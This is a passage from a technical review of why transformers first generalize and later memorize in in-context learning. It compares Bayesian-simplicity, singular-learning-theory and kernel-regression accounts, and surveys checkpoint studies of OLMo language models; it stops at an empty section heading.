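Doubling the penalty makes the time four times as long, and halving the loss advantage as well makes it sixteen times as long. Someone who stopped training after 100,000 steps would see memorizing in the first two cases and generalizing in the third, and might conclude that a task-diversity threshold lies between them. In this theory, such a threshold depends on how long the network is trained. Every finite pool eventually leads to memorizing if f_mem has the lower loss, though the wait can be extremely long. Gibson and colleagues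 instead expect a network to keep generalizing indefinitely once the pool is too large for it.

Wurgaft and colleagues also predicted that the time to transience, N\*, would grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, and it did in their urn models. The regression models of Raventós and colleagues don't contradict this, even though the time t\* grew only as M^0.47 in them, because t\* is the step at which a model comes closest to ridge regression and N\* is the later step at which it is halfway to f_mem. The formula can't predict t\*, because it describes a learner that starts as a perfect generalizer and can only move away from generalizing.

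### How well does the formula fit?

To test the formula, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the losses of f_mem and f_gen directly and estimated their complexity by file compression. They bundled each predictor's code with any stored data it needed, such as the table of urns, then compressed the bundle with four standard programs and used the smallest compressed size.

That left three free parameters, α, β and γ, which they fitted to the transformers' predictions separately for each of 72 maps. Each map covers 11 training runs with different pool sizes, observed throughout training. They used 80% of the combinations of pool size and training time for the fit and the rest to check it.

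The formula predicted the transformers' outputs well on both parts. In regression, the average R² was 0.97, so the formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the outputs on average. The average agreement in classification was 0.92, and the average rank correlation for urns was 0.97. These high scores were easier to achieve than they look, because the test sequences came from pool tasks, where f_mem and f_gen often make similar predictions. Stronger evidence comes from the calculated weight p, which correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the relative-distance score in all three settings, although the fit did not use that score.

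The formula also needs only three parameters, and all three are necessary. Without α, the formula predicted memorization much too early, and without β, it penalized complexity far too heavily. Park and colleagues had fitted separate mixture weights for every combination of pool size and training time, which would take more than 900 parameters for many of these maps.

The prior odds depend strongly on β. Suppose f_mem compresses to 40,000 bits and f_gen to 10,000. If the difference counted in full (β = 1), the prior odds against f_mem would be 2^30,000 to one, and no realistic amount of training could overcome them. With β = 0.3, the penalty is 5.7 nats and the odds are about 290 to one. With β = 0.2, the penalty is 1.4 nats and the odds are only 4 to one.

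The fitted β fell roughly exponentially as the multi-layer perceptrons got wider. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models penalize complexity less, which would explain why they memorize more. But they fitted β separately for each width, so the formula describes the effect of width but did not predict it. Wider perceptrons might also simply memorize faster, which could lower the fitted β too.

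### Does it measure simplicity?

File compression is a crude way to measure what is simple for a transformer. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, and the size of a compressed file gives only an upper limit on it. Wurgaft and colleagues also didn't count the software library that both predictors use for basic operations. Ridge regression, for instance, needs a matrix inverse, which takes one short command in code but may take a transformer several layers. The researchers acknowledge that some of these operations may be easier for a transformer than others.

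The measure failed in three classification conditions. With few item-label pairs, the two predictors had similar losses and compressed to about the same size, so the formula gave neither a clear advantage, yet the transformers memorized. Wurgaft and colleagues then multiplied the size of f_gen's code by five in these three conditions. This restored a good fit, though the formula still gave memorizing too little weight for some small pools. Copying a label from the context is evidently harder for a transformer than the length of the code suggests. But because Wurgaft and colleagues chose the correction after seeing the results, the improved fit isn't evidence that simplicity explains them.

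The choice of two candidates also limits what the theory can explain. Wurgaft and colleagues ask why a network that doesn't memorize would learn the predictor that matches the wider task distribution rather than another imperfect solution. Their formula can't explain this, because they chose f_mem and f_gen after observing that trained models resemble them. A network could also store half the tasks, or always predict zero, which is simpler than either f_mem or f_gen. Regression models do predict zero early in training, but the analysis excludes that period. On Markov chains there are at least four candidates. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that extending the theory to more candidates would be straightforward, but they have not done so.

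A good fit also doesn't identify the mechanism. When Gibson and colleagues made the induction head form more slowly, the threshold about doubled, although neither predictor had become more complex or less accurate. The formula could match this change only with refitted parameters, whereas the race between circuits predicts that the threshold should rise. The formula also doesn't explain why networks that differ only in their random seed can end up on opposite sides of a threshold, because it gives a single mixture for a given pool and training time. The maps couldn't show such a split because they had only one run per pool size.

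But the formula covers cases that explanations based on particular circuits don't, such as the urn models, in which the general solution appeared and faded without induction heads. Wurgaft and colleagues regard loss and complexity as the forces behind the competition between circuits, and leave open how training produces these forces. Turnbull and Simon derive the same order of events for a simpler kind of model without fitting any curves to training runs.

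### Complexity as room to move

Carroll and colleagues had earlier arrived at a similar trade-off using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory also describes a Bayesian learner, but one that is uncertain about the network's weights. Many settings of the weights make almost the same predictions, so a solution corresponds to a region of settings. The learner gives more probability to regions with low loss, but also to large regions, because they contain more of the prior probability.

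The measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, λ. It is small if the weights can move in many directions with little effect on the loss, and large if they have to be set precisely. In an ordinary statistical model where each of d parameters matters, λ equals d/2. In a neural network with d parameters, λ is usually much lower than d/2, so it works as a measure of how many parameters effectively matter.

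If Δλ is the coefficient of the memorizing solution minus that of the general one, the log-odds of memorizing after n training examples are approximately

nΔL − Δλ log n

The penalty grows with n because more data require the weights to be set more precisely, but the first term grows faster and eventually wins. With ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 20, the learner switches to memorizing after about 20,000 examples. The two formulas have the same general shape but respond differently to changes:

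| Change | Time to transience, Wurgaft and colleagues (α = 0.5) | Time to transience, Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the complexity penalty | 4 times as long | 2.2 times as long |
| Twice the penalty and half the loss advantage | 16 times as long | 4.6 times as long |

Carroll and colleagues do not use their formula to calculate training times. It applies to Bayesian inference, and ordinary training, which adjusts the weights step by step, is a different process. They take from it only the expected pattern:

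- With few tasks, memorizing has both the lower loss and the lower complexity, so the network should go straight to dMMSE.
- With an intermediate number, memorizing has the lower loss but the higher complexity, so the network should approach ridge regression first.
- With many tasks, memorizing is much more complex and only slightly more accurate, so the network should stay with ridge regression for the whole run.

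Their two-layer regression models followed this pattern. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of dMMSE. It began to rise after about 2,600 of 150,000 steps with 16 tasks and after 14,700 with 128. The principal component analysis showed that the models' predictions on a task from the pool also moved towards those of ridge regression before reaching those of dMMSE. Up to the threshold, the more tasks a model had, the further its predictions first moved towards ridge regression.

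### Measuring the complexity of trained networks

Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for the trained networks because the pattern alone doesn't show that complexity causes it. From each network's final weights, they took thousands of small, noisy steps that stayed nearby and measured how much the loss rose on average. A large rise means that the weights can change only a little without raising the loss much, so λ is high.

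For small pools, the estimates supported the explanation. The memorizing networks became more complex as the number of tasks rose, and they became more complex than the ridge-regression networks at about the pool size where transience began. The difference in loss between dMMSE and ridge regression shrank as the pool grew, also as expected.

Above 32 tasks, however, the estimated complexity of the memorizing networks stopped rising, although the theory predicts that it should keep growing. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks compute dMMSE only approximately. For still larger pools, no network ended up memorizing, so the complexity of memorization could not be estimated. The theory can explain the threshold only if memorizing many tasks is much more complex, and that claim is therefore untested.

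Measurements during training were also mixed. In some models trained on task pools of intermediate size, λ rose sharply at about the time the models began to move towards dMMSE, as expected if a simple solution gives way to a complex one. In models nearer the threshold, the rise was weak or missing. λ fell in all the models late in training, which may have hidden the effect.

Carroll and colleagues also discuss why transience stops, given that a Bayesian learner would eventually memorize any finite pool of tasks, but they reach no conclusion. Training may have been too short, although near the threshold the error on new tasks was lowest after about 30,000 of the 150,000 steps. The network may have lacked capacity, which they don't rule out even though it had 2.65 million weights and 256 tasks amount to only 2,048 coefficients. It may also become less able to change late in training, or training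 may not follow Bayesian rules closely enough.

Researchers can compress the code for a predictor whether or not a network has learned it, but the compressed size is weak evidence of how simple the predictor is for that network. The local learning coefficient describes a solution in an actual network, but researchers can measure it only for solutions that some network has reached. Wurgaft and colleagues agree that a measure like the local learning coefficient could improve their formula.

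### Occam's razor inside a sequence

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) also connects in-context learning with simplicity, through compression. When a model is trained to predict each item in a sequence from the items before it, its total loss equals the number of bits needed to encode the sequence using its predictions. To keep this number low, the model has to predict well after only a few examples, which favors simple rules that don't fit the noise.

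They tested this by training some transformers to predict the targets of new inputs, and others to reproduce targets already in the context through a narrow summary, which kept them from just looking the targets up. With short contexts, the first group did better on new inputs in every problem they tried. The second group overfitted, for example by drawing wiggly curves through 15 noisy points. With long contexts, the difference disappeared.

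This explains why a trained model infers simple rules from its context, but not why it would learn f_gen rather than f_mem. Both predict the next item, and f_mem needs fewer bits to do so on tasks from the pool. Its disadvantage is the number of bits needed to describe its list, which the training loss doesn't include. Elmoznino and colleagues note that a complete description of the data would have to include the learning method itself. They suggest that when the pool is diverse, a network may lack the capacity to encode it and may instead learn a simpler approximation that covers more tasks.

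### Is the general solution "non-Bayesian"?

Raventós and colleagues called the general solution non-Bayesian because a Bayesian who knew the training pool would use dMMSE. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the assumptions. Both sides agree on the facts, and the disagreement disappears once the prior and the level of the decision are specified:

| What the learner is uncertain about | Prior | Best choice |
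|---|---|---|
| Which task produced this sequence | The training pool | f_mem |
| Which task produced this sequence | The wider task distribution | f_gen |
| Which predictor to use | Simpler predictors are more probable | f_gen at first, f_mem after enough training |

Raventós and colleagues meant the standard in the first row, by which their models above the threshold are indeed not Bayesian. By the standard in the second row, the same models are close to optimal. The third row concerns training, where choosing f_gen can be reasonable even though it has the higher training loss. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a network that never stops using ridge regression is instead an example of "non-Bayesian pre-training", because a Bayesian learner would eventually have switched to dMMSE.

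Elmoznino and colleagues call such explanations "just-so stories". They object that nobody specifies a network's prior in advance, so one can explain any result afterward by saying that the network must have had the right prior. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid part of this criticism because they fixed the form of the prior and predicted training conditions they had not used for the fit. But the objection applies to the parameter β, which they refitted for every map, and to the factor of five in classification.

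Their formula is also less Bayesian than it appears. The weight p depends only on training and is the same for every sequence, but a full Bayesian would also update it using the current context. Suppose p is 50% and the context contains 70 reds and 30 blues from a new urn. The regular forecasts 50% red and the newcomer 70%, so the fixed mixture gives 60%. But this sequence is about 1,300 times as probable for the newcomer as for the regular, so a full Bayesian would give the regular almost no weight and forecast 70%.

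Wurgaft and colleagues tested only on sequences from pool tasks, where the difference matters less, and they propose testing on new tasks next. Park and colleagues' transformers did slightly better on new Markov chains than a fixed mixture predicted, perhaps because the transformers adjusted the mixture to the context.

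## Is the general solution an unfinished form of memorizing?

The explanations so far treat f_mem and f_gen as rivals, with the contest either between circuits or between accuracy and simplicity. Turnbull and Simon instead see f_gen as an early stage of learning f_mem. They argue that training always pushes a model towards f_mem, but that the model learns f_mem piece by piece, and the first pieces add up to something close to f_gen. They call this underfitting because a model that can handle new tasks hasn't finished learning its training tasks. They derive the result for linear regression using kernel regression, a simple type of model, and then test part of it on transformers.

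### A line through a curve

The earlier pool with only the tasks +1 and −1 shows how this could happen. For this pool, the formula for dMMSE simplifies to

ŵ = tanh(Xᵀy/σ²)

Xᵀy is the sum of each input in the context times its target. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that is steep around zero and levels off at +1 and −1. So once the context clearly favors one of the two tasks, the estimate is practically +1 or −1.

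Now suppose a model can't reproduce the curve yet and can only use a straight line. The line that fits the curve best, averaged over contexts from the pool, is

ŵ = Xᵀy/(C + 2 + σ²)

The table compares the estimates for the new task 0.5, again with σ² = 0.25 and identical examples (x = 1, y = 0.5).

| Examples in the context | Straight line | Ridge regression | dMMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
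| 4 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The line is a rough approximation of dMMSE, but with a long context it gives almost the right answer for a task outside the pool. If the model then learned the bends in the dMMSE curve, its training loss would fall, but its estimate for that task would get worse.

### How kernel regression learns

Kernel regression predicts the target for a new input from the targets of similar training inputs. A fixed formula, the kernel K, measures how similar two inputs are. In this case, one input z is an entire context together with the new input whose target the model must predict. The prediction is

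f̂(z) = Σⱼ aⱼK(z, zⱼ), with a = (R + δI)⁻¹t

The zⱼ are the training contexts, t is the list of their targets, R is the table of similarities between all pairs of training contexts, and δ is a small penalty. The kernel never changes during training, which makes kernel regression similar to the random feature network described earlier. With infinitely many random features, the two can be equivalent.

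Every kernel has a set of basic functions, called eigenfunctions, that it learns more or less independently. If one averages K(z, z′)φ(z′) over all contexts z′, an eigenfunction φ comes back unchanged except for a factor λ, its eigenvalue. Any target function is a sum of eigenfunctions with suitable coefficients. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, show that the model learns about this fraction of each component:

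λ/(λ + κ)

The number κ is the same for all components and falls as the training set grows. When κ is 0.1, the model has learned 91% of a component with λ = 1 but only 1% of one with λ = 0.001. When κ has fallen to 0.0001, it has learned nearly all of the first and 91% of the second. Without the penalty δ, the fractions add up to exactly the number of training examples, so with a training set of fixed size, the model can learn more of one component only by learning less of others.

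This tendency to learn components with large eigenvalues first is called spectral bias. In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020), for instance, the error fell faster for telling handwritten 0s from 1s than 8s from 9s. The error formulas are exact only in an idealized limit, but according to *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025), they hold closely in practice.

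### The three phases

Turnbull and Simon studied kernels that depend only on the lengths of two contexts and the angle between them. The eigenfunctions of such kernels are approximately polynomials, and their eigenvalues shrink as the degree rises. A term's degree is the number of values it multiplies together, so a target times an input times the new input has degree three.

Only odd degrees contribute to f_mem, because reversing the sign of every number in a context also reverses the expected target. The model learns them in this order:

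| Phase | Degree | What the model learns | Statistic of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | To apply the average training task to the new input | Mean |
| 2 | 3 | To estimate the task from the context | Mean and covariance |
| 3 | 5 | Corrections with products of two targets | Skewness |
| 3 | 7 | Corrections with products of three targets | Kurtosis |

In phase 1, the model ignores the examples in the context. In phase 2, it can handle new tasks. In phase 3, corrections pull its estimates towards the stored tasks, as the bends in the S-curve do. Further corrections follow at higher degrees.

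Reaching the end of phase 2 takes roughly C²D²/2 training sequences, or about 8,200 for D = 8 and C = 16. There are about that many degree-two components, which don't help with the prediction but have larger eigenvalues than the useful degree-three component.

Turnbull and Simon first checked the theory with kernel regression on 16 tasks with five coefficients each. The measured errors closely followed the predicted curves up to 50,000 training sequences. The predicted error on new tasks reaches a minimum at the end of phase 2 and then rises to dMMSE's error, but most of this rise occurs at training set sizes far too large for exact kernel regression.

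They therefore trained a random feature network on eight tasks with four coefficients, for about 3.4 billion sequences. It learned the degree-three component between about 100,000 and a million sequences, and its error on new tasks was lowest when that component was complete. After about 10 million sequences, the error rose as the degree-five component appeared. The network therefore showed transience even though its features are fixed from the start and it can't form new circuits.

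The network's random features, however, approximate a kernel that Turnbull and Simon designed to need less data. This kernel has no even-degree terms, and its predictions are always proportional to the new input. An ordinary kernel has the same useful components, and its measured errors matched the theory up to about 25,000 sequences, but it would need far more data to reach phase 3. So the experiments show that a model can generalize and then memorize without learning features, but they don't show that it can do so efficiently.

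### How close is degree three to ridge regression?

At the end of phase 2, the estimate is approximately

ŵ = μ̂ + (Xᵀy − Cμ̂)/(C + D + 1)

where μ̂ is the average of the training tasks and the inputs have variance 1. The model starts from the average task and corrects it using the context. As the context grows, the two terms with μ̂ cancel out. If μ̂ is zero, the formula reduces to the straight line from the example, apart from the noise term σ² in the denominator.

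Ridge regression estimates the weights as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy. When the inputs are independent with variance 1 and the context is long, XᵀX is close to C times the identity matrix. Ridge regression also divides Xᵀy by approximately C in this case, so the two estimates nearly agree.

With shorter contexts, XᵀX differs noticeably from this average. Like linear attention, the degree-three formula can't correct for the actual inputs and shrinks every estimate by the same factor. On average, it recovers a fraction C/(C + D + 1) of a new task. For D = 8, that is 64% with 16 examples and 92% with 100.

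The difference in error is larger than these percentages suggest. By a rough calculation for D = 8, C = 16 and σ² = 0.25, the degree-three estimate has a squared error of about 2.9 on new tasks, excluding noise in the target, compared with less than 0.3 for ridge regression and 8 for always predicting zero. This helps explain why the random feature network never quite reached ridge regression in the earlier experiment that varied the number of tasks.

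Linear attention can't go beyond degree three, as the formula of Gu and colleagues shows, so it never reaches phase 3 and can't show transience.

The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on large pools matched ridge regression, so they must have learned more than the degree-three term. Part of what they need beyond it is a degree-five component that corrects for the actual inputs in the context. For D = 8 and C = 16, this component would recover another 21% of the task. Kernel regression learns it in phase 3, along with terms that memorize. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks able to adapt their features often learn it earlier if the pool has little skewness.

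### What a Gaussian lacks

The pool's cumulants, a series of statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail, give a more exact relation between the two solutions. Each cumulant contains only information that the lower ones don't. The first is the mean. The second is the covariance, which measures how widely the tasks spread in each direction and how their coefficients vary together. The third, skewness, measures asymmetry. The fourth, kurtosis, measures how often values fall far from the center compared with a bell curve.

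For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants after the second are zero. The pool of +1 and −1 has the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian, and its skewness is also zero. The two first differ in kurtosis, which for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average fourth power minus 3. The kurtosis is −2 for the pool and 0 for the Gaussian.

Suppose that someone calculates the memorizing predictor but knows only the mean and covariance of the pool, and fills in the rest with a Gaussian. Turnbull and Simon show that the result is exactly ridge regression, with the mean and covariance of the pool in place of those of the wider distribution:

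ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²Σ̂⁻¹)⁻¹(Xᵀy + σ²Σ̂⁻¹μ̂)

Here Σ̂ is the covariance of the pool. If the pool has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, this is the usual formula for f_gen. Unlike the degree-three approximation, it holds for contexts of any length. We can therefore truncate f_mem by limiting either the degree of the polynomial or the statistics of the pool that it uses. Only the second method gives ridge regression exactly, and it is the one that matters for transformers.

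It also suggests a different reason why a larger pool helps. The differences between the cumulants of a random pool and those of the wider distribution shrink in proportion to 1/√M, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves them. The covariance becomes more even, which improves the general solution, and the higher cumulants approach zero, which leaves less to memorize. Turnbull and Simon conclude that how Gaussian the pool is matters, rather than how many tasks it contains.

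Their earlier experiment with varying numbers of tasks supports only the first half of this. They stopped each run once the network's error on new tasks was close to the optimum for degree three, and estimated that learning the degree-five terms would require at least a hundred times as much data. The runs therefore show how the quality of the general solution depends on the pool of tasks, but not when memorizing begins.

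### Generalizing from four tasks

If only the mean and covariance matter in phase 2, very few tasks should be enough. A pool needs at least D + 1 tasks to have a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction. In three dimensions, the smallest such pool is four tasks at the corners of a regular tetrahedron centered on zero.

Turnbull and Simon trained a random feature network on such a pool, with 96 examples per context. After about a million sequences, it began to estimate new tasks from the context, and it came close to generalizing perfectly. When training ended after roughly 800 million sequences, it showed no sign of memorizing the four tasks. Turnbull and Simon expect it would memorize them eventually.

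This was a single run, but it shows that a model can generalize from as few as four tasks if they are spread evenly. The long context is a more likely reason that the pool resists memorizing than a Gaussian shape, since a tetrahedron is far from Gaussian. With 96 examples for three coefficients, ridge regression is already very accurate on the four training tasks, so memorizing them can hardly reduce the loss. This fits the theory, in which the coefficients of the memorizing terms shrink in proportion to 1/C.

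### Transformers and kurtosis

To test whether transformers also memorize through higher-order statistics, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer models on three pools of 256 tasks each, with D = 8, C = 16 and σ² = 0.25. They adjusted each pool to have a mean of exactly zero and a variance of one in every direction.

| Pool | How they made it | Overall size of the kurtosis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
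| Ordinary | Random Gaussian draws | 5.2 to 5.7 | Memorizing began first |
| Reduced kurtosis | 128 vectors and their negatives, optimized | 2.4 | Memorizing began later |
| No kurtosis | 128 vectors and their negatives, optimized | 0.002 or less | No memorizing during training |

All the models first approached ridge regression, then began to memorize in the order the theory predicts. The number of tasks was the same for all of them, so that number alone can't determine when a transformer memorizes.

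The pools differed in more than kurtosis, though. Including the negative of every vector removes skewness and all the other odd cumulants, and the optimization also reduced the sixth cumulant. No symmetric pool had ordinary kurtosis, so part of the delay between the first two pools may come from the missing skewness. The comparison between the last two is cleaner, because both were symmetric and went through the same optimization.

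The runs were also fairly short, at 300,000 steps of 64 sequences each, or about 75,000 sequences per task. With a pool of this size, the standard runs of Raventós and colleagues would have supplied 500,000 sequences per task. The model trained without kurtosis might therefore have memorized the tasks if training had continued, as the theory predicts.

The difficulty of storing the tasks probably doesn't explain the delay. A symmetric pool is easier to store than an ordinary one, because 128 vectors and a rule for reversing their signs describe all 256 tasks. The complexity penalty in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula should therefore be smaller for symmetric pools, and models trained on them should memorize sooner unless the loss advantage of f_mem is also much smaller. Turnbull and Simon report only slight differences between the pools in how dMMSE performs on new tasks, but the formula depends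 on dMMSE's advantage on pool tasks.

The number of tasks still matters indirectly, because it limits how closely a pool can match a Gaussian. A symmetric pool of 256 tasks in eight dimensions has 1,024 adjustable numbers. By a rough count, matching a Gaussian's covariance and kurtosis imposes 366 conditions, and matching the sixth cumulant adds 1,716. There are more conditions than adjustable numbers, so a pool of this size generally can't match a Gaussian at every order.

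The claim about Gaussian pools also depends on the wider distribution being Gaussian. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold when they drew tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has excess kurtosis. The best predictor for new tasks then also uses higher-order statistics, so ignoring them no longer distinguishes the general solution from the memorizing one. A natural extension would be to consider how closely the pool matches the wider distribution, whatever its shape, but the theory doesn't cover this.

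### Do ordinary networks learn in the same order?

Networks that adapt their features also tend to learn simple statistics first. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) introduced this idea for image classifiers. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues trained classifiers on real images and tested them on artificial ones that matched each class only in low-order statistics, such as the mean and covariance. The classifiers did well on these artificial images early in training but later lost this ability, much as regression models lose the general solution.

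*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) describes the same order in diffusion models, which generate images. A similar paradox arises there, because a diffusion model that fully minimized its training loss would only reproduce its training images.

These studies make the proposed order of learning more plausible for transformers, but they concern statistics of the inputs, whereas Turnbull and Simon's theory concerns statistics of the hidden tasks. The reason for the order is also uncertain. *Position* (2026) points out that spectral bias differs from the preference for low-order statistics, and that neither may be fundamental. Networks might learn frequent patterns first, and those patterns might happen to be simple.

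### Is there still a role for circuits?

The random feature network shows that transience doesn't require competing circuits. In-context learning doesn't require attention, either. Tong and Pehlevan (2024) found in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* that plain multi-layer perceptrons, which have no attention, learned regression in context about as well as transformers with the same amount of computation. But a transformer may still use circuits to do what a simpler model does without them.

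*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes theories of learning and studies of circuits as work on the same system at different levels of abstraction, like physics and biology. Turnbull and Simon both co-wrote it, so this is not an independent endorsement, but the two accounts fit together in places.

In the kernel theory, every useful component depends on the context only through sums over its examples, such as the sum of each input times its target. The model combines these sums with the new input. The task-vector circuit of Gibson and colleagues also uses an average over the context, and it can both memorize and generalize. On either account, a model could switch between memorizing and generalizing by changing how it uses the same summary of the context.

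But the kernel theory can't replace the circuit explanations. Like the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, it predicts a single course of training for each pool, so it can't explain the differences between random seeds or the effect of slowing down the induction head. Simon, Kunin and colleagues also note that models with fixed features often overestimate how much data a network needs, because they can't adapt to the problem.

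The results conflict most sharply over whether a model must generalize before it can memorize. In the kernel theory it must, because f_mem contains the general solution and adds corrections to it. But the classification network in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* could develop the strategy that competes with in-context learning without learning in context first. Both results can be right because the tasks differ. In classification, a network can learn which label belongs to an item without first learning to compare items in the context, but in regression, memorizing and generalizing both start by estimating the task from the examples.

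## Do language models trained on text behave in the same way?

Nobody has shown that large language models go through the same stages as small transformers trained on artificial tasks. One reason is that text doesn't come with a list of tasks. A web page may contain a recipe, a joke and comments in Spanish, and it is unclear how many tasks that makes. Without a list, researchers can't count M, look for a task-diversity threshold or calculate what f_mem and f_gen would predict.

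Language models also use their weights and the context at the same time. As in the earlier example of translating "chien", a correct answer doesn't show whether the model could have learned an unfamiliar rule from the context.

One way around this is to make stored knowledge useless. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) built prompts from random tokens (words or pieces of words). In one test, the prompt contained a random string, then unrelated tokens, then the beginning of the string again, and the model had to continue it. They used the Pythia models, which come with checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The models could follow these patterns even though such strings are very unlikely to occur in any training text, but they did worse with rare tokens. A method that didn't use the weights' information about individual tokens would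 work equally well with rare and common tokens.

### Prompts with a tempting wrong answer

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead wrote prompts in which a shallow pattern and the intended task lead to different answers. They tested checkpoints of two families of open models, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion).

Their flipped-label test resembles the swapped labels in the character experiments. The prompt contains 24 to 100 short texts, such as movie reviews, with the labels reversed, so "a great movie" has the label "Negative". A model that follows the examples gives the next text the reversed label, while one that follows its training gives it the usual label.

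In the misleading-pattern tests, all the examples are correct, but their answers happen to form a sequence or to be identical:

| Test | Examples in the prompt | Question | Answer from the pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Good reviews labeled "Negative", bad ones "Positive" | A good review | Positive (the usual label) | Negative |
| Counting up | 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
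| Same answer | Several equations, all with the solution 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |

Accuracy rose and fell repeatedly during training, so the models did not become steadily better at resisting such patterns. On the counting test, which had 32 examples in each prompt, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The drop and recovery together took 40 billion tokens, less than 2% of the training up to that point. Wen and colleagues call this "mode-hopping". They also saw it with common misconceptions and with trick questions whose intuitive answer is wrong.

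### Is it only noise?

Wen and colleagues checked several ordinary explanations for the swings. The models' scores on ten common data sets were stable throughout training, so the swings did not reflect changes in general ability. The choice of examples did not cause them either, since each score is an average over four random selections.

Accuracy can also exaggerate a small change, because a model switches from the right answer to a wrong one as soon as the wrong one becomes slightly more probable. But the swings also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers.

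The researchers tested whether the optimizer was moving the weights back and forth by training a checkpoint for one more step, with various batch sizes and learning rates. Even a large step hardly changed the answers. They also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints, which should cancel fluctuations around a stable solution. This reduced the swings but did not remove them. The training data were in random order, so a change of subject matter can't easily explain the swings either.

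Measurement noise is therefore unlikely to explain the swing from 81% to 0%. But all the questions in the counting test have the same misleading pattern, so a shift in the balance between counting and calculating can flip most of the answers at once without the whole network changing.

How far a single checkpoint follows its examples also depends heavily on the kind of prompt. On flipped labels, the correlation between scores for two collections of movie reviews was only 0.43, and between sentiment and topic data it was near zero. Scores on paraphrased versions of the same reviews did rise and fall together.

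Larger models followed the intended task more often. OLMo3-7B stayed near 0% throughout training on one of the same-answer tests, a letter-counting task. OLMo3-32B often succeeded on the same prompts but could suddenly fail again. With some flipped reviews, the smaller models always used the usual labels, while the larger ones often followed the examples. But larger models also use more computation per token, and they had no advantage when Wen and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of computation.

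The swings may affect what a model learns later. Wen and colleagues picked two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, one that did well on most of their tests (after 4.5 trillion tokens) and one that did badly (after 4.9 trillion). They trained both on mathematics and then tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%. The earlier one also did better than the final checkpoint of the original training run. This compares only a few checkpoints from a single run, so it shows that the last checkpoint isn't always the best starting point, but not how often choosing a checkpoint by these tests would give a better one.

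### How this differs from transience

In the small transformers, in-context learning usually faded once and stayed away. In OLMo3, the lost ability came back, sometimes by the next checkpoint.

The tests also measure different things. In the counting test, the wrong answer comes from the context and the right one requires arithmetic stored in the model's weights, so a fall from 81% to 0% is not a switch from in-context to in-weights learning. Only in the flipped-label test do the examples conflict with stored associations, and even in that test the model needs its weights to recognize a good review.

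Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits for shallow patterns form early and compete with more general ones for the network's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which circuits prevail. The claim about capacity is a conjecture, but they tested the claim about data by continuing to train an OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three selections of text. The score on the counting test kept swinging when the text was selected at random. It became stable and high on text selected because it had raised the score in the original run, and stable and low on text that had lowered it. The choice of data can therefore control the swings, at least on the test used to select the data. This doesn't confirm the conjecture about capacity, because it would also be true if the network had capacity to spare.

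A preference for simple solutions doesn't explain the swings well either. Wen and colleagues calculated several measures of complexity from the networks' activity and gradients, and the measures' average correlations with the scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. But the researchers had picked the best layer for each measure, and random numbers selected the same way reached about 0.4. Checkpoints that scored equally well could also be simple or complex by these measures.

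### From copying to using definitions

Other studies of checkpoints found slower changes, mostly towards more general uses of the context. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used made-up words to distinguish copying from applying a rule. One prompt defines four endings: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then gives three examples, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for "big many wug". By these definitions, the correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending of the most similar example answers "wug-or-um". The endings change with every prompt, so the model can't have memorized the answer during training.

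To find which part of the prompt controlled the answer, the researchers blocked attention to one word or ending at a time and measured how much the model's preference changed. In OLMo-2-7B, an earlier OLMo model, the misleading "-um" at first had more influence than the word "many" in the question. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion training tokens. Accuracy rose above chance only later, after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began to write the correct form without a list of options after about 3.6 trillion.

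Of sixteen other series of checkpoints, four ended above the researchers' criterion for accuracy, one succeeded partly, and eleven failed. OLMo-2-13B briefly went back to relying on the misleading example, and an older OLMo model switched between the example and the question several times before settling on the question. But overall, the successful models moved from copying to applying the definitions.

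*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a similar order of learning in two OLMo-2 models. Both could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested, after 21 or 42 billion training tokens. When each label occurred only once, the model had to use the query's class to find the right one. The 7-billion-parameter model could do this by 630 billion tokens and still could after 3.9 trillion, but the 1-billion-parameter model never learned to.

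### What happens to induction heads?

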